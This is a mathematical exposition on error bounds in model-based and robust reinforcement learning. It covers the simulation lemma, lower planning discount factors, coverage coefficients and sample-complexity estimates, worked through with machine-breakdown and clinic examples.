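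An error this small is easy to make. If the true breakdown probability is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples contain no breakdowns. The nominal model then sets the breakdown probability to zero and overstates the machine's value at γ = 0.99 by 9.

Lobel and Parr (2024) use this construction in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* and point out that discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the process with probability 1−γ at every step, so a breakdown adds to the rate at which rewards stop. At γ = 0.9 the process ends 10% of the time, and an extra 0.1% hardly changes the value, but at γ = 0.99 it ends only 1% of the time, and the same 0.1% reduces the value by about a tenth.

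### Why the errors cannot keep adding up

The lemma's bound becomes too pessimistic for larger errors. It reaches the maximum possible value, and is therefore uninformative, once β/2 reaches (1−γ)/γ, which is 11% at γ = 0.9 but only 1% at γ = 0.99. Lobel and Parr attribute this to the proof, which allows the same amount of probability to be misplaced at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced.

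Their own proof avoids this by tracking how much the two models' state distributions still overlap. It amounts to running the two models side by side from the same state and having them make the same move whenever possible. While they are together, they separate with probability at most β/2 per step, so after t steps they are still together with probability at least (1−β/2)ᵗ. Until they separate their rewards are identical, and afterwards the rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1−β/2)ᵗ, and the discounted sum is

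$$|V_1 - V_2| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\beta/2)}$$

The machine reaches this bound exactly, so no smaller bound can hold for all systems. Replacing 1 − (1−β/2)ᵗ with the larger tβ/2 gives the simulation lemma, because the sum of tγᵗ is γ/(1−γ)². This also explains the square, since the chance that an error has occurred grows with the number of steps, and the value adds up that chance over the whole horizon.

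The table applies both bounds to the running example, using the L1 radius for each sample size.

| Samples per pair (n) | Radius β | Lemma, γ = 0.9 (max. value 10) | Exact limit, γ = 0.9 | Lemma, γ = 0.99 (max. value 100) | Exact limit, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.161 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 796 | 89 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 252 | 72 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 80 | 44 |
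| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 25 | 20 |

At γ = 0.99 and n = 1,000, the exact limit is lower than the other bound, which is absurdly large, but it still permits an error of 89 out of 100. The two bounds agree for small β, so without further information about the system, the factor 1/(1−γ)² is unavoidable when β is small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

The same amplification lowers robust values. In the running example, after 1,000 samples without a breakdown, the L1 ball still allows an 8% probability of moving to an unseen next state. At γ = 0.99, this lowers the machine's robust value to 11, compared with a nominal value of 100. The loss from acting on such values is a separate question, covered in the next section.

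### Absolute and relative error

Part of the growth in the error comes from the growth in the largest possible value, which is 1/(1−γ). As a share of that maximum, the lemma's bound is γβ/(2(1−γ)), with only one factor of the horizon. In the machine example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the absolute loss a hundredfold, from 0.09 to 9.0, but the relative loss only tenfold, from 0.9% to 9%.

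The number of samples needed depends heavily on whether the value error is measured in absolute terms or relative to the maximum value. Since β shrinks like 1/√n, n must grow like 1/(1−γ)⁴ to keep the absolute error fixed, but only like 1/(1−γ)² to keep the relative error fixed. In the running example at γ = 0.9, the lemma requires about 52,000 samples per pair for a value error of 1, which is 10% of the maximum. At γ = 0.99, it requires about 630 million for an error of 1, or 6.3 million for an error of 10, which is again 10% of the maximum. A variance argument discussed later removes one factor of the horizon from these counts.

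### When the amplification is milder

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to change how models are learned rather than look for a better version of the lemma. That makes sense if β is the only information the planner has. But the machine is an extreme case because it has one irreversible failure that destroys all future value. Most systems have some feature that makes model errors less harmful.

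One such feature is recovery. Suppose repairs return a broken machine to work with probability 0.2 per period. The values of the two states then differ by at most 5, however close γ is to 1, because a breakdown loses only about five periods of income. Overlooking a breakdown probability of 0.001 then causes a value error of 0.03 at γ = 0.9 and 0.47 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.09 and 9.0 without repairs.

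In general, the proof allows the actual range of V₂ to replace its maximum of 1/(1−γ):

$$|V_1 - V_2| \le \frac{\gamma\beta}{2(1-\gamma)}\,\bigl(\max V_2 - \min V_2\bigr)$$

If the range stays bounded as γ approaches 1, one factor of the horizon disappears. The range stays bounded when the system mixes quickly, meaning that its starting state soon stops affecting where it is likely to be. Kearns and Singh also treat the problem of maximising average reward without discounting. The effective horizon is then infinite, and their analysis uses a policy's mixing time instead.

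Errors also matter less in states the policy seldom visits. Petrik and colleagues keep track of the states in which the one-step errors occur, instead of applying the largest error everywhere. If state s has radius β(s) for the policy's action and the policy's occupancy of it is d(s), their argument gives, in the units used here,

$$|V_1 - V_2| \le \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_s d(s)\,\beta(s)$$

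In the running example, a state with 200 samples has a radius of 0.36. If that state accounts for 1% of the policy's occupancy, it adds 0.16 to the bound at γ = 0.9. Using a radius of 0.36 for every state would give a bound of 16, which is above the maximum value.

A planner who has only the nominal model can compute either of these refinements but not both together, because the identity takes the occupancy from one model and the value range from the other, and one of the two is always the unknown true model. Model error at a state that is rare in the data still matters if the new policy visits that state often. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma that averages the model error over the data, and this version needs an extra term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data.

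Finally, the real horizon may be short. If a task always ends after H steps, Lobel and Parr's finite-horizon form of the standard lemma bounds the error by βH(H−1)/4, even without discounting. For ten steps and n = 1,000 in the running example, this bound is 3.6, so a planner who uses γ = 0.99 in a ten-step task has a much smaller error bound than the 796 in the table.

### Planning with a lower discount factor

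The planner can plan as if the horizon were shorter, even though it usually cannot change how the system behaves. The discount factor γ is still used to evaluate the policy, but a smaller one, γ′ < γ, is used to compute it. Lowering γ′ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the multiplier on model error from 4,950 to 45, but introduces a bias that more data cannot remove.

For example, suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, and another gives nothing for 20 steps and then 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99 the options are worth 50 and 82. At γ′ = 0.9 they appear to be worth 5 and 1.2, so even with a perfect model the planner chooses the first and loses 32 in value at γ = 0.99.

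Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, put the gain and the price into one bound. If the planner computes the nominal policy with γ′ and the rewards are known, then with probability at least 1−δ its suboptimality gap is at most

$$\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma'}\right] + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma')^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_{\gamma'}|}{\delta}}$$

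The bracket is the bias, the most value that can be lost by ignoring distant rewards. The other term is the estimation error, which has a factor of 2 because the planner may misjudge both the best policy and the chosen one. Π_γ′ is the set of policies that would be optimal at γ′ for some transition probabilities. At γ′ = 0 the set contains only the policy that maximises immediate reward (if there are no ties). As γ′ approaches 1, it normally grows to at least A^(S−2) policies, or 256 of the 1,024 in the running example. A short horizon therefore gives the planner fewer policies that could overfit the data.

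With γ = 0.99 and all 1,024 policies counted, this bound is smallest at an effective planning horizon of about √n/10 steps, up to the full 100. That is three steps at n = 1,000, where the bound guarantees a gap of at most 98 out of 100, and 30 steps at n = 100,000, where it guarantees a gap of at most 85. The bound explains why the best planning horizon should grow with the data, but it does not guarantee a good policy.

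The experiments are more encouraging. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and estimated each from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten steps. With policies evaluated at γ = 0.99, the planning discount factor that gave the smallest loss averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. However, these MDPs favour short horizons because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so they mix fast and contain few long-delayed rewards. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that the benefit of a lower discount factor depends strongly on the amount and distribution of the data and on the mixing rate.

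A similar pattern appears with learned simulators. *HaM-World* (2026) tested four control tasks, keeping the learned model fixed and varying only how many steps the planner looked ahead. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's standard setting. Some of that drop may come from the search, since longer plans are harder to optimise when the planner samples the same number of them.

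In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) found that a lower discount factor can greatly improve play in Tetris. They noted that it also reduces the standard error bounds, but that these bounds are too loose to account fully for the improvement.

The bias is often far below the bracket in the bound. It is zero whenever the same policy is optimal at γ′ and γ. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate an earlier result that limits it using two properties of the system: the range κ of the optimal values at γ′, and the largest L1 distance α between the next-state probabilities of two actions in the same state. The bias is at most

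$$\frac{(\alpha/2)\,\kappa\,(\gamma-\gamma')}{(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(1-\gamma(1-\alpha/2)\bigr)}$$

With γ = 0.99, γ′ = 0.9, κ = 3 and α = 0.2, this is 25, compared with 90 for the bracket. If actions don't affect the next state, α = 0 and the planner can safely maximise immediate reward.

These are properties of the true model, so the planner can't use them directly to choose γ′. Jiang and colleagues tried cross-validation instead. They computed policies from two thirds of the data with several values of γ′, evaluated them at γ in a model built from the remaining third, and repeated this with each third held out. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed γ′ at each sample size. They warn that a model built from a small validation set gives biased values, for the same reason the nominal model does.

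### A lower discount factor as a robust method

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the optimal value at a lower discount factor equals a pessimistic value over a set of models. If we add an absorbing state with value zero, and the worst-case model diverts a share 1 − γ′/γ of every transition to it, the expected next value p·V shrinks by the factor γ′/γ. Discounting by γ then gives γ′ p·V. For γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.9, the diverted share is 9%, an L1 distance of 0.18, which is about the radius in the running example with 780 samples per pair.

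Lowering the discount factor also has a weakness, because it diverts the same share for every state-action pair, regardless of how many samples the pair has. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that lowering the discount factor gives the same policy as adding imaginary observations to each pair in proportion to its real ones and spreading them evenly over the next states. For the same two discount factors, a pair with 1,000 records gets 100 imaginary observations and a pair with three gets 0.3, although the pair with three needs the correction more.

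In the clinic example, lowering γ′ shrinks the estimated values of both treatments by the same factor, so the planner still prefers the new treatment at any positive γ′. The robust planner switches to the standard treatment because the two radii differ.

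## How far can the robust policy fall short of the best policy?

If the uncertainty set contains the true model and no radius exceeds β, the robust policy's suboptimality gap is at most γβ/(1−γ)². The proof is short because the robust value is already a guaranteed lower bound on the robust policy's true value, so the simulation lemma is needed only for the optimal policy.

### The main bound

Let P be the true model, π* the optimal policy in that model and π_R the robust policy. Write V(π) for a policy's value under P and R(π) for its robust value, all from the same starting state. Then

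$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_R) \;\le\; V(\pi^*) - R(\pi_R) \;\le\; V(\pi^*) - R(\pi^*)$$

The inequality on the left holds because the uncertainty set contains the true model, so the robust policy's true value is at least its robust value. The inequality on the right holds because the robust policy has the highest robust value of all policies, including the optimal one. The robust policy's true value therefore falls short of the optimal policy's by at most the difference between the optimal policy's true value and its robust value.

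In the clinic example, suppose the new treatment's real recovery rate is 50%. The optimal policy then uses the standard treatment, whose value drops from 5.4 to 4.95 in the worst case, so the gap is at most 0.45. The new treatment has only three records, but that doesn't affect this bound. If the real rate is 70%, the optimal policy uses the new treatment, whose value drops from 6.3 to 0.9 in the worst case. The bound is then 5.4, although the actual gap is 0.9.

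It remains to bound the drop. For each state-action pair, the true vector and the worst-case vector both lie within β of the estimate, so they are at most 2β apart. Putting 2β into the simulation lemma in place of β gives

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_R) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This bound holds from every starting state at once. It is twice the lemma's bound for the nominal model because the true model and the worst-case model may lie on opposite sides of the estimate.

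The actual loss can come fairly close to this. Suppose a machine earns 1 per period until it breaks down, which happens with probability 1% per period. The estimate from the data is 3% and the radius is 0.04, so the worst case is 5%. At γ = 0.9, running the machine is worth 9.17 in reality and 6.90 in the worst case. If the owner can instead rent it out for a guaranteed 0.7 per period, which is worth 7, the robust policy rents it out and loses 2.17. The optimal policy's value drops by 2.28 between the true model and the worst case, and the formula gives 3.6.

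### How many samples the bound requires

Setting the bound equal to a target gap ε and inserting the L1 radius gives

$$n = \frac{2\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}$$

The logarithm grows in proportion to S, so n, the number of samples per pair, is of order S/((1−γ)⁴ε²). The table applies this result to the running example. The columns headed "sharper" use Lobel and Parr's exact limit, again with 2β in place of β.

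| Samples per pair (n) | Radius β | Bound, γ = 0.9 (max. value 10) | Sharper, γ = 0.9 | Bound, γ = 0.99 (max. value 100) | Sharper, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.161 | 14.5 | 5.9 | 1,592 | 94 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 503 | 83 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 159 | 61 |
| 209,000 | 0.011 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 110 | 52 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 50 | 33 |
| 25,300,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 10 | 9.1 |

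Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10% of the maximum value takes about 209,000 samples per pair at γ = 0.9, or 4.2 million in all. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 25 million per pair, or 507 million in all. Guaranteeing an absolute gap of at most 1 at γ = 0.99 would take 2.5 billion per pair.

No policy can have a gap larger than 1/(1−γ), so the bound is uninformative once β reaches (1−γ)/γ. This happens with fewer than about 2,100 samples per state-action pair at γ = 0.9 and fewer than about 253,000 at γ = 0.99. The sharper version never exceeds the maximum value, but it is still weak for small datasets. With 1,000 samples per pair and γ = 0.99, it guarantees only that the gap is at most 94 out of a possible 100. To guarantee a gap of at most 10% of the maximum, it requires only 19% fewer samples.

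These numbers are for the worst case, and the robust policy may do far better on a particular system. The bound also gives no reason to prefer the robust policy, because Petrik and colleagues prove the same bound for the nominal policy, γβ/(1−γ)² when converted to rewards in [0,1]. The two policies' guarantees differ only when some state-action pairs have more data than others.

### Only the optimal policy's data matter

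With uneven data, each pair has its own radius β(s,a), and using the largest one everywhere is wasteful. The previous section's identity expresses the drop as a sum of one-step errors, weighted by how often the policy makes each of them in the true model. If d*(s) is the optimal policy's occupancy of state s from a given starting point, this gives

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_R) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_s d^*(s)\,\beta\bigl(s,\pi^*(s)\bigr)$$

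The sum is the average radius along the optimal policy's path. Petrik and colleagues prove this inequality with an extra term for a baseline policy, which their method uses when the robust policy fails a safety check.

For example, suppose the optimal policy spends 90% of its time in states where its action has 100,000 samples and 10% in states where its action has 1,000. The other action has only 100 samples in every state. The average radius along the optimal path is 0.031, so at γ = 0.9 the gap is at most 2.7. Using the largest radius in the dataset, 0.51, would give a bound of 46, which is too large to be useful.

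State-action pairs that the optimal policy never visits don't affect the bound, because a planner can lose value in only two ways. It can choose a policy that looks better than it is, or reject the optimal policy because its worst case looks bad. Containment limits the first loss. An action with few samples has a large ball and therefore a low worst case, so the planner chooses it only if that worst case is still attractive. The second loss depends on how well the data describe the optimal policy's transitions.

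Under the worst-case model, the optimal policy may reach states that it never reaches in reality, where the data may be poor. This does not add to the bound, because the bound already allows for a loss of the full 1/(1−γ) from a misplaced transition.

The proof also works with any other policy in place of π*. For every policy π at once, the robust policy's true value is at least π's true value minus π's drop. If the data cover the optimal policy poorly but a nearly optimal one well, the robust policy is still guaranteed to do almost as well as the nearly optimal one. Uehara and Sun (2021) study offline reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy from a fixed dataset without the chance to experiment. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* states their guarantee in this form and allows the comparison policy to depend on the whole history. They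 contrast their condition with the one behind many older guarantees, which required the data to cover every policy's path.

### The coverage coefficient

The average radius is awkward to use when planning how much data to collect, because it depends on every pair's count. A single number can summarise how well the data match the optimal policy. Let μ(s,a) be the share of the N samples that come from pair (s,a). The coverage coefficient is

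$$C = \max_{s}\; \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu\bigl(s,\pi^*(s)\bigr)}$$

Other actions don't matter, because their occupancy under the optimal policy is zero. If C = 5, no state-action pair is more than five times as common under the optimal policy as in the data. The best case is C = 1, when the frequencies in the data exactly match those of the optimal policy.

To turn C into a sample size, write L for log(SA·2^S/δ). A pair on the optimal path has Nμ samples, and by the definition of C this is at least N·d*(s)/C. Its radius is therefore at most √(2LC/(N·d*(s))). Multiplying by d*(s) and adding up the states gives

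$$\sum_s d^*(s)\,\beta\bigl(s,\pi^*(s)\bigr) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2LC}{N}}\;\sum_s\sqrt{d^*(s)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2LCS}{N}}$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The occupancies sum to one, so the sum of their square roots is at most √S, with equality when the policy divides its time equally among all states. The gap is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\,S}{N}\,\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

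Since L also grows like S, a gap of ε takes N of order S²C/((1−γ)⁴ε²).

In the running example, suppose all 20 pairs have the same number of samples and the optimal policy divides its time equally among the ten states. Then C = 0.1/0.05 = 2, and the formula again gives 4.2 million samples at γ = 0.9. If the data came from the optimal policy, C would be 1 and half as many samples would be enough.

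Wang, Xiong and Zou (2024), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this order for a robust policy with L1 balls. They also account for the randomness in the counts when each sample's pair is drawn at random, which the argument above ignored. With high probability, every pair on the optimal path whose expected count exceeds 8 log(NS/δ) has an actual count of at least a twelfth of the expected one. Pairs below that threshold may have no samples, but the definition of C implies that the optimal policy rarely visits them. These pairs together add a term to the bound that falls like 1/N, faster than the main term.

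This more general result has looser constants. For C = 2, a gap of 1 at γ = 0.9 and an overall failure probability of 5%, their theorem requires about 1.3 billion samples, roughly 300 times the figure above. The theorem is more useful for understanding how the requirement grows than for deciding how many samples to collect.

Wang and colleagues define C with a cap, replacing d*(s) by 1/S whenever it is larger. The cap helps when the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state. In the running example with equal samples per pair, the average radius is then the same as before, and so is the gap, but the uncapped C rises to nearly 20, which makes the planner appear to need ten times as much data. The increase comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which treats a policy with a high peak in its occupancy as if it also spread over all the other states. With the cap, C stays at 2, though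 another part of the bound grows by a constant factor.

### When the data miss the optimal policy

C can be large even for a big dataset collected in a reasonable-looking way. Suppose a corridor has ten states, and one action moves forward by one state while the other returns to the start. Moving forward in the last state means staying there, and the optimal policy always moves forward. If the data come from a long run of random actions, only one sample in 1,024 is of the forward action in the last state. At γ = 0.99 the optimal policy's occupancy of that state-action pair is 91%, so C is about 935. C would be 18 if every pair had the same number of samples. Random exploration therefore needs about 51 times as much data as equal sampling for the same guarantee, and each extra state in the corridor roughly doubles C.

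If the optimal policy uses a pair with no samples, C is infinite. The bound with the average radius still works, because two probability vectors are never more than 2 apart in L1 distance, so the pair's ball of radius 2 counts as a radius of 1 in the sum. An unseen pair with 1% of the optimal policy's occupancy adds 0.9 to the bound at γ = 0.9, and 99 at γ = 0.99. The second number is large because an occupancy of 1% means about one visit per effective horizon, and a single visit could leave the process in the worst state forever. More samples from other pairs don't reduce this part of the bound.

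*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two slot-machine arms. All the data come from one arm, which pays out half the time. In a collection of models fitted to these data, predictions differed about ten times more for the unseen arm than for the familiar one. A planner that subtracts a large enough penalty for this disagreement always picks the familiar arm, however good the other one is.

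Ni and colleagues propose instead a policy that averages over plausible models and keeps learning once deployed. It tries the unseen arm briefly and then settles on the better one. This policy did slightly worse than staying with the familiar arm when the unseen arm was worse, but clearly better when the unseen arm was better. As explained earlier, an adaptive policy cannot raise the worst-case guarantee over a closed rectangular set, but it can greatly narrow the gap to the best policy in models where the robust policy misses a good action.

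### What happens when a condition fails

The theorem assumes that the uncertainty set contains the true transition probabilities, the states are described correctly, the environment stays the same, the rewards are known, and the robust problem is solved exactly. The set does not need to be rectangular, because the chain of inequalities at the start holds for any set, but rectangularity matters for finding the robust policy.

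**Containment.** This fails with probability at most δ if the data meet the conditions for the radius. When it fails, the robust policy's true value may be below its robust value, so the planner loses the lower bound as well as the bound on the gap. The damage depends on how far outside the set the true model lies. Suppose every true vector is within β + η of its estimate, so that it misses the ball by at most η. Some model in the set is then within η of the true one. Applying the simulation lemma to both policies shows that the gap is at most

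$$\frac{\gamma(\beta+\eta)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and that the robust value overstates the policy's true value by at most γη/(2(1−γ)²). A near miss therefore does little harm unless the horizon is long.

The same formula applies if the system changes after the data were collected and each transition vector moves by at most η. Since only β shrinks with more data, the bound levels off at γη/(1−γ)². For a change of 0.01 in L1 distance, which moves half a percentage point of probability, this limit is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Enlarging every ball by η restores the lower bound but does not remove the permanent term.

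**Correct states.** The records may omit something that affects the next state, such as the patients' health in the earlier clinic example. Suppose a machine's chance of failure depends on wear, but the records show only whether it is running. The estimated breakdown rate is an average over the levels of wear that occurred under the old maintenance schedule. A new policy that services the machine less often will produce more wear and a higher breakdown rate, so no single true vector exists for the ball to contain. This failure is the most dangerous of the four because neither the radius nor the robust value reveals it.

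A similar failure occurs if the planner narrows the set using false assumptions, such as ruling out a transition that can happen. Uehara and Sun explicitly require the true model to belong to the class of models the planner considers. If the planner uses a finite table of probabilities without such restrictions, the class contains every MDP with the right states.

The bound on the gap assumes that the solver finds an exact solution. If the solver returns a policy whose robust value is within ξ of the highest possible, that value is at least R(π*) − ξ instead of R(π*), and the gap grows by at most ξ. The lower bound still holds as long as the solver reports the robust value of the policy it returns.

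ξ is easy to control for a rectangular set. If the planner starts the robust recursion from V = 0, the estimates only rise, because rewards are never negative. The policy that looks best after t rounds then has a robust value at least as high as the current estimate, so ξ is at most γᵗ/(1−γ). The 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 917 rounds at γ = 0.99 mentioned earlier therefore add no more than 0.01 to the gap. The guarantee is weaker if the planner starts from an arbitrary guess, because an error of 0.01 in the values can add up to 2γ/(1−γ) times as much to the gap, which is 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), which studies sets of fixed radius, likewise starts from zero and states its guarantee for the policy obtained after a finite number of rounds.

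Computation is thus rarely the bottleneck in small problems. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of rounds by about 14, but the number of samples needed for the same relative gap by 121. Computation can be the bottleneck for sets that are not rectangular, such as Uehara and Sun's, which limits the average error over the data instead of the error at each pair. Heuristics exist for such sets, but a planner who uses one doesn't know ξ.

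### What the planner can compute

The planner can compute every radius and the robust value from the data, but the optimal policy, its occupancy and C all depend on the true model. The refined bounds therefore show what makes a dataset good, but the planner can't use them to certify a particular policy. If the records come from skilled operators, the planner may have good reason to think C is small, but can't confirm it from the records alone, because an action nobody tried might be much better.

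It is possible to bound the gap without knowing any of these quantities. The planner solves the robust Bellman equation a second time with a maximum over each ball in place of the minimum. For an L1 ball this means moving up to β/2 of probability to the best next state. The solution U is the highest value that any policy has in any model in the set. Under containment the optimal policy's true value cannot exceed U, so

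$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_R) \;\le\; U - R(\pi_R)$$

In the clinic, the most optimistic model lets everyone recover under the new treatment, so U = 9. The robust value is 4.95, so the gap is at most 9 − 4.95 = 4.05. This bound is wide because the data include only three records of the new treatment.

This computed bound is never worse than γβ/(1−γ)², which follows from repeating the main proof with the most optimistic model in place of the true one. It is often much better, because it uses each pair's own radius and the values actually involved. It holds on the same containment event as the other results, so it does not lower the overall confidence. It also shows where more data would help most, namely at pairs that the optimistic policy relies on but that have few samples.

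The planner can also use the range of the computed robust values. Wang and colleagues compare the optimal policy's Bellman equation with the robust one, state by state. In their comparison, the one-step errors multiply the robust values, which the planner knows, instead of the unknown values in the optimal policy's worst case. It follows that

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_R) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl(\max R - \min R\bigr)$$

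where the maximum and minimum are over starting states, for the robust policy. If the system recovers quickly from setbacks and the robust values differ by at most 5, a gap of 10 at γ = 0.99 takes about 63,000 samples per pair instead of 25 million.

Behzadian and colleagues prove a related bound that depends on how far each ball extends in the direction of the computed values. However, they compare the robust value with the best value any policy could guarantee at the same confidence level. That guaranteed value can be far below the optimal policy's true value, as in the clinic when the new treatment's real recovery rate is 70%.

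## Does the set have to contain the true model?

The set doesn't have to contain the true model. The proof in the previous section used containment only to conclude that the robust policy's true value is at least its robust value. A much weaker condition is enough. Write R for the robust policy's robust values, one for each state. For the action a that the policy takes in state s, the set needs only to satisfy

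$$\min_{q\in\mathcal P(s,a)} q\cdot R \;\le\; p(s,a)\cdot R$$

where p(s,a) is the true vector. The worst vector in the set must give a next-step value no higher than the true one does, and it makes no difference whether p(s,a) itself is in the set.

Petrik and Russell prove that this condition makes R a lower bound on the policy's true value. Since R solves the robust Bellman equation, the condition implies that R(s) is at most r(s,a) + γp(s,a)·R. Repeatedly substituting this bound for the R on the right-hand side never lowers that side, which converges to the true value. If the condition fails by at most η in each state, the robust value exceeds the true value by at most γη/(1−γ).

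### One direction instead of every direction

Containment protects against errors in p̂ in every direction. The weaker condition concerns only the error (p̂ − p)·R, so it looks in one direction, that of the value function. For a value function V fixed before anyone sees the data, p̂·V is an average of n independent numbers, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. If D is the difference between the largest and smallest entries of V, then with probability at least 1−δ every state-action pair satisfies

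$$(\hat p-p)\cdot V \;\le\; D\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{SA}{\delta}}$$

The L1 ball gives the same expression with SA·2^S in place of SA, because it covers all 2^S subsets of next states. The table shows how many samples per pair each argument needs to limit the one-step error to 1% of D, for A = 2 and δ = 0.05.

| States (S) | Samples per pair, all directions | Samples per pair, one fixed direction | Ratio |
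|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | 30,000 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 388,000 | 41,000 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 3,520,000 | 53,000 | 66 |

An L1 ball can achieve this saving with a smaller radius if the planner knows how V ranks the states. The worst case in the ball moves probability from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Its expected value is therefore no higher than the true one if, for every k, p̂ overestimates the total probability of the k best states by at most β/2. There are only S−1 such groups, so Petrik and Russell replace 2^S with S in the formula for the radius. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all the groups at once, which removes this factor of S too and gives β = √(2 log(SA/δ)/n).

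With 1,000 equally likely next states and 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the radius falls from 1.19 to 0.146. The average L1 distance between p̂ and p is about 0.74, so the smaller ball almost never contains the true vector. Still, with probability at least 95%, the worst-case expected value over the ball is no higher than the true expected value for all 2,000 pairs at once, for any value function with the given ranking.

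### The value function comes from the same data

The planner computes its value function R from p̂ rather than fixing it in advance, so R may be high in exactly the states whose probabilities p̂ overestimates. If R could depend arbitrarily on the sampling errors, the union over 2^S subsets would be necessary again.

When the data for all other states are fixed, the estimates at a state s affect the rest of R only through R(s), because the other states' Bellman equations refer to s only through its value. So as the estimates at s vary, the possible value functions form a curve instead of filling an S-dimensional space.

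*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) turns this observation into a proof for the nominal policy. The proof replaces s with an absorbing state, which the system never leaves, and gives it a reward of (1−γ)u per step so that its value is u. The new value function V_u doesn't depend on the samples from s, so the standard inequalities apply to it. If u equals the value that s had before the replacement, V_u is the original value function. That value depends on the data, so the proof takes a union bound over a grid of values of u. Changing u changes each entry of V_u by at most the same amount, so the nearest grid point is a close enough substitute.

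A grid of K points adds log K to the logarithm. In the running example at γ = 0.9, a thousand points spaced 0.01 apart raise it from 6.0 to 12.9. The logarithm for the L1 ball is the same, because 2¹⁰ is also about a thousand, so with ten states looking in one direction no longer saves anything. With 1,000 states, the same grid raises the logarithm from 10.6 to 17.5, which is still 40 times smaller than the L1 ball's 704.

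*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) eliminates the grid for the nominal policy. For each u, the proof defines a mismatch, which is u minus the value that the Bellman equation assigns to s when the other states have values V_u. This mismatch always rises with u, because raising u by 1 raises the other values by at most 1, and discounting shrinks that increase. The sampling error to be bounded equals the mismatch under the true transition vector at the planner's computed value of s. It therefore lies between the mismatches at any point below that value and any point above it. The proof picks two such points without using the samples for the pair in question, so it needs a concentration inequality at two points instead of a whole grid.

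### Variance instead of range

The square-root bound above uses the full range D of the value function, as if the next state were equally likely to be the best or the worst. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the next state's value instead:

$$(\hat p-p)\cdot V \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(V)}{n}\log\frac{SA}{\delta}}+\frac{D}{3n}\log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

The earlier machine breaks down with probability 0.001 per period. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 91 while it works and nothing once it is broken. Because breakdowns are rare, the standard deviation of the next value is only 2.9. With 100,000 samples per pair and a logarithmic term of 6.0, as in the running example, Hoeffding's inequality limits the one-step error to 0.50 and Bernstein's limits it to 0.033.

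Other systems have large variance at some steps, but no system can have it at every step. Let Σ(s) be the variance of the total discounted reward from state s under a fixed policy. It obeys a Bellman equation of its own:

$$\Sigma(s)=\gamma^2\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(V)+p\cdot\Sigma\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty about which state comes next, and the other is the uncertainty that remains after arriving there. Since the total reward lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), its variance is at most 1/(1−γ)². The one-step variances over the effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps can therefore add up to at most order 1/(1−γ)², so the typical one-step variance along a path is at most of order 1/(1−γ).

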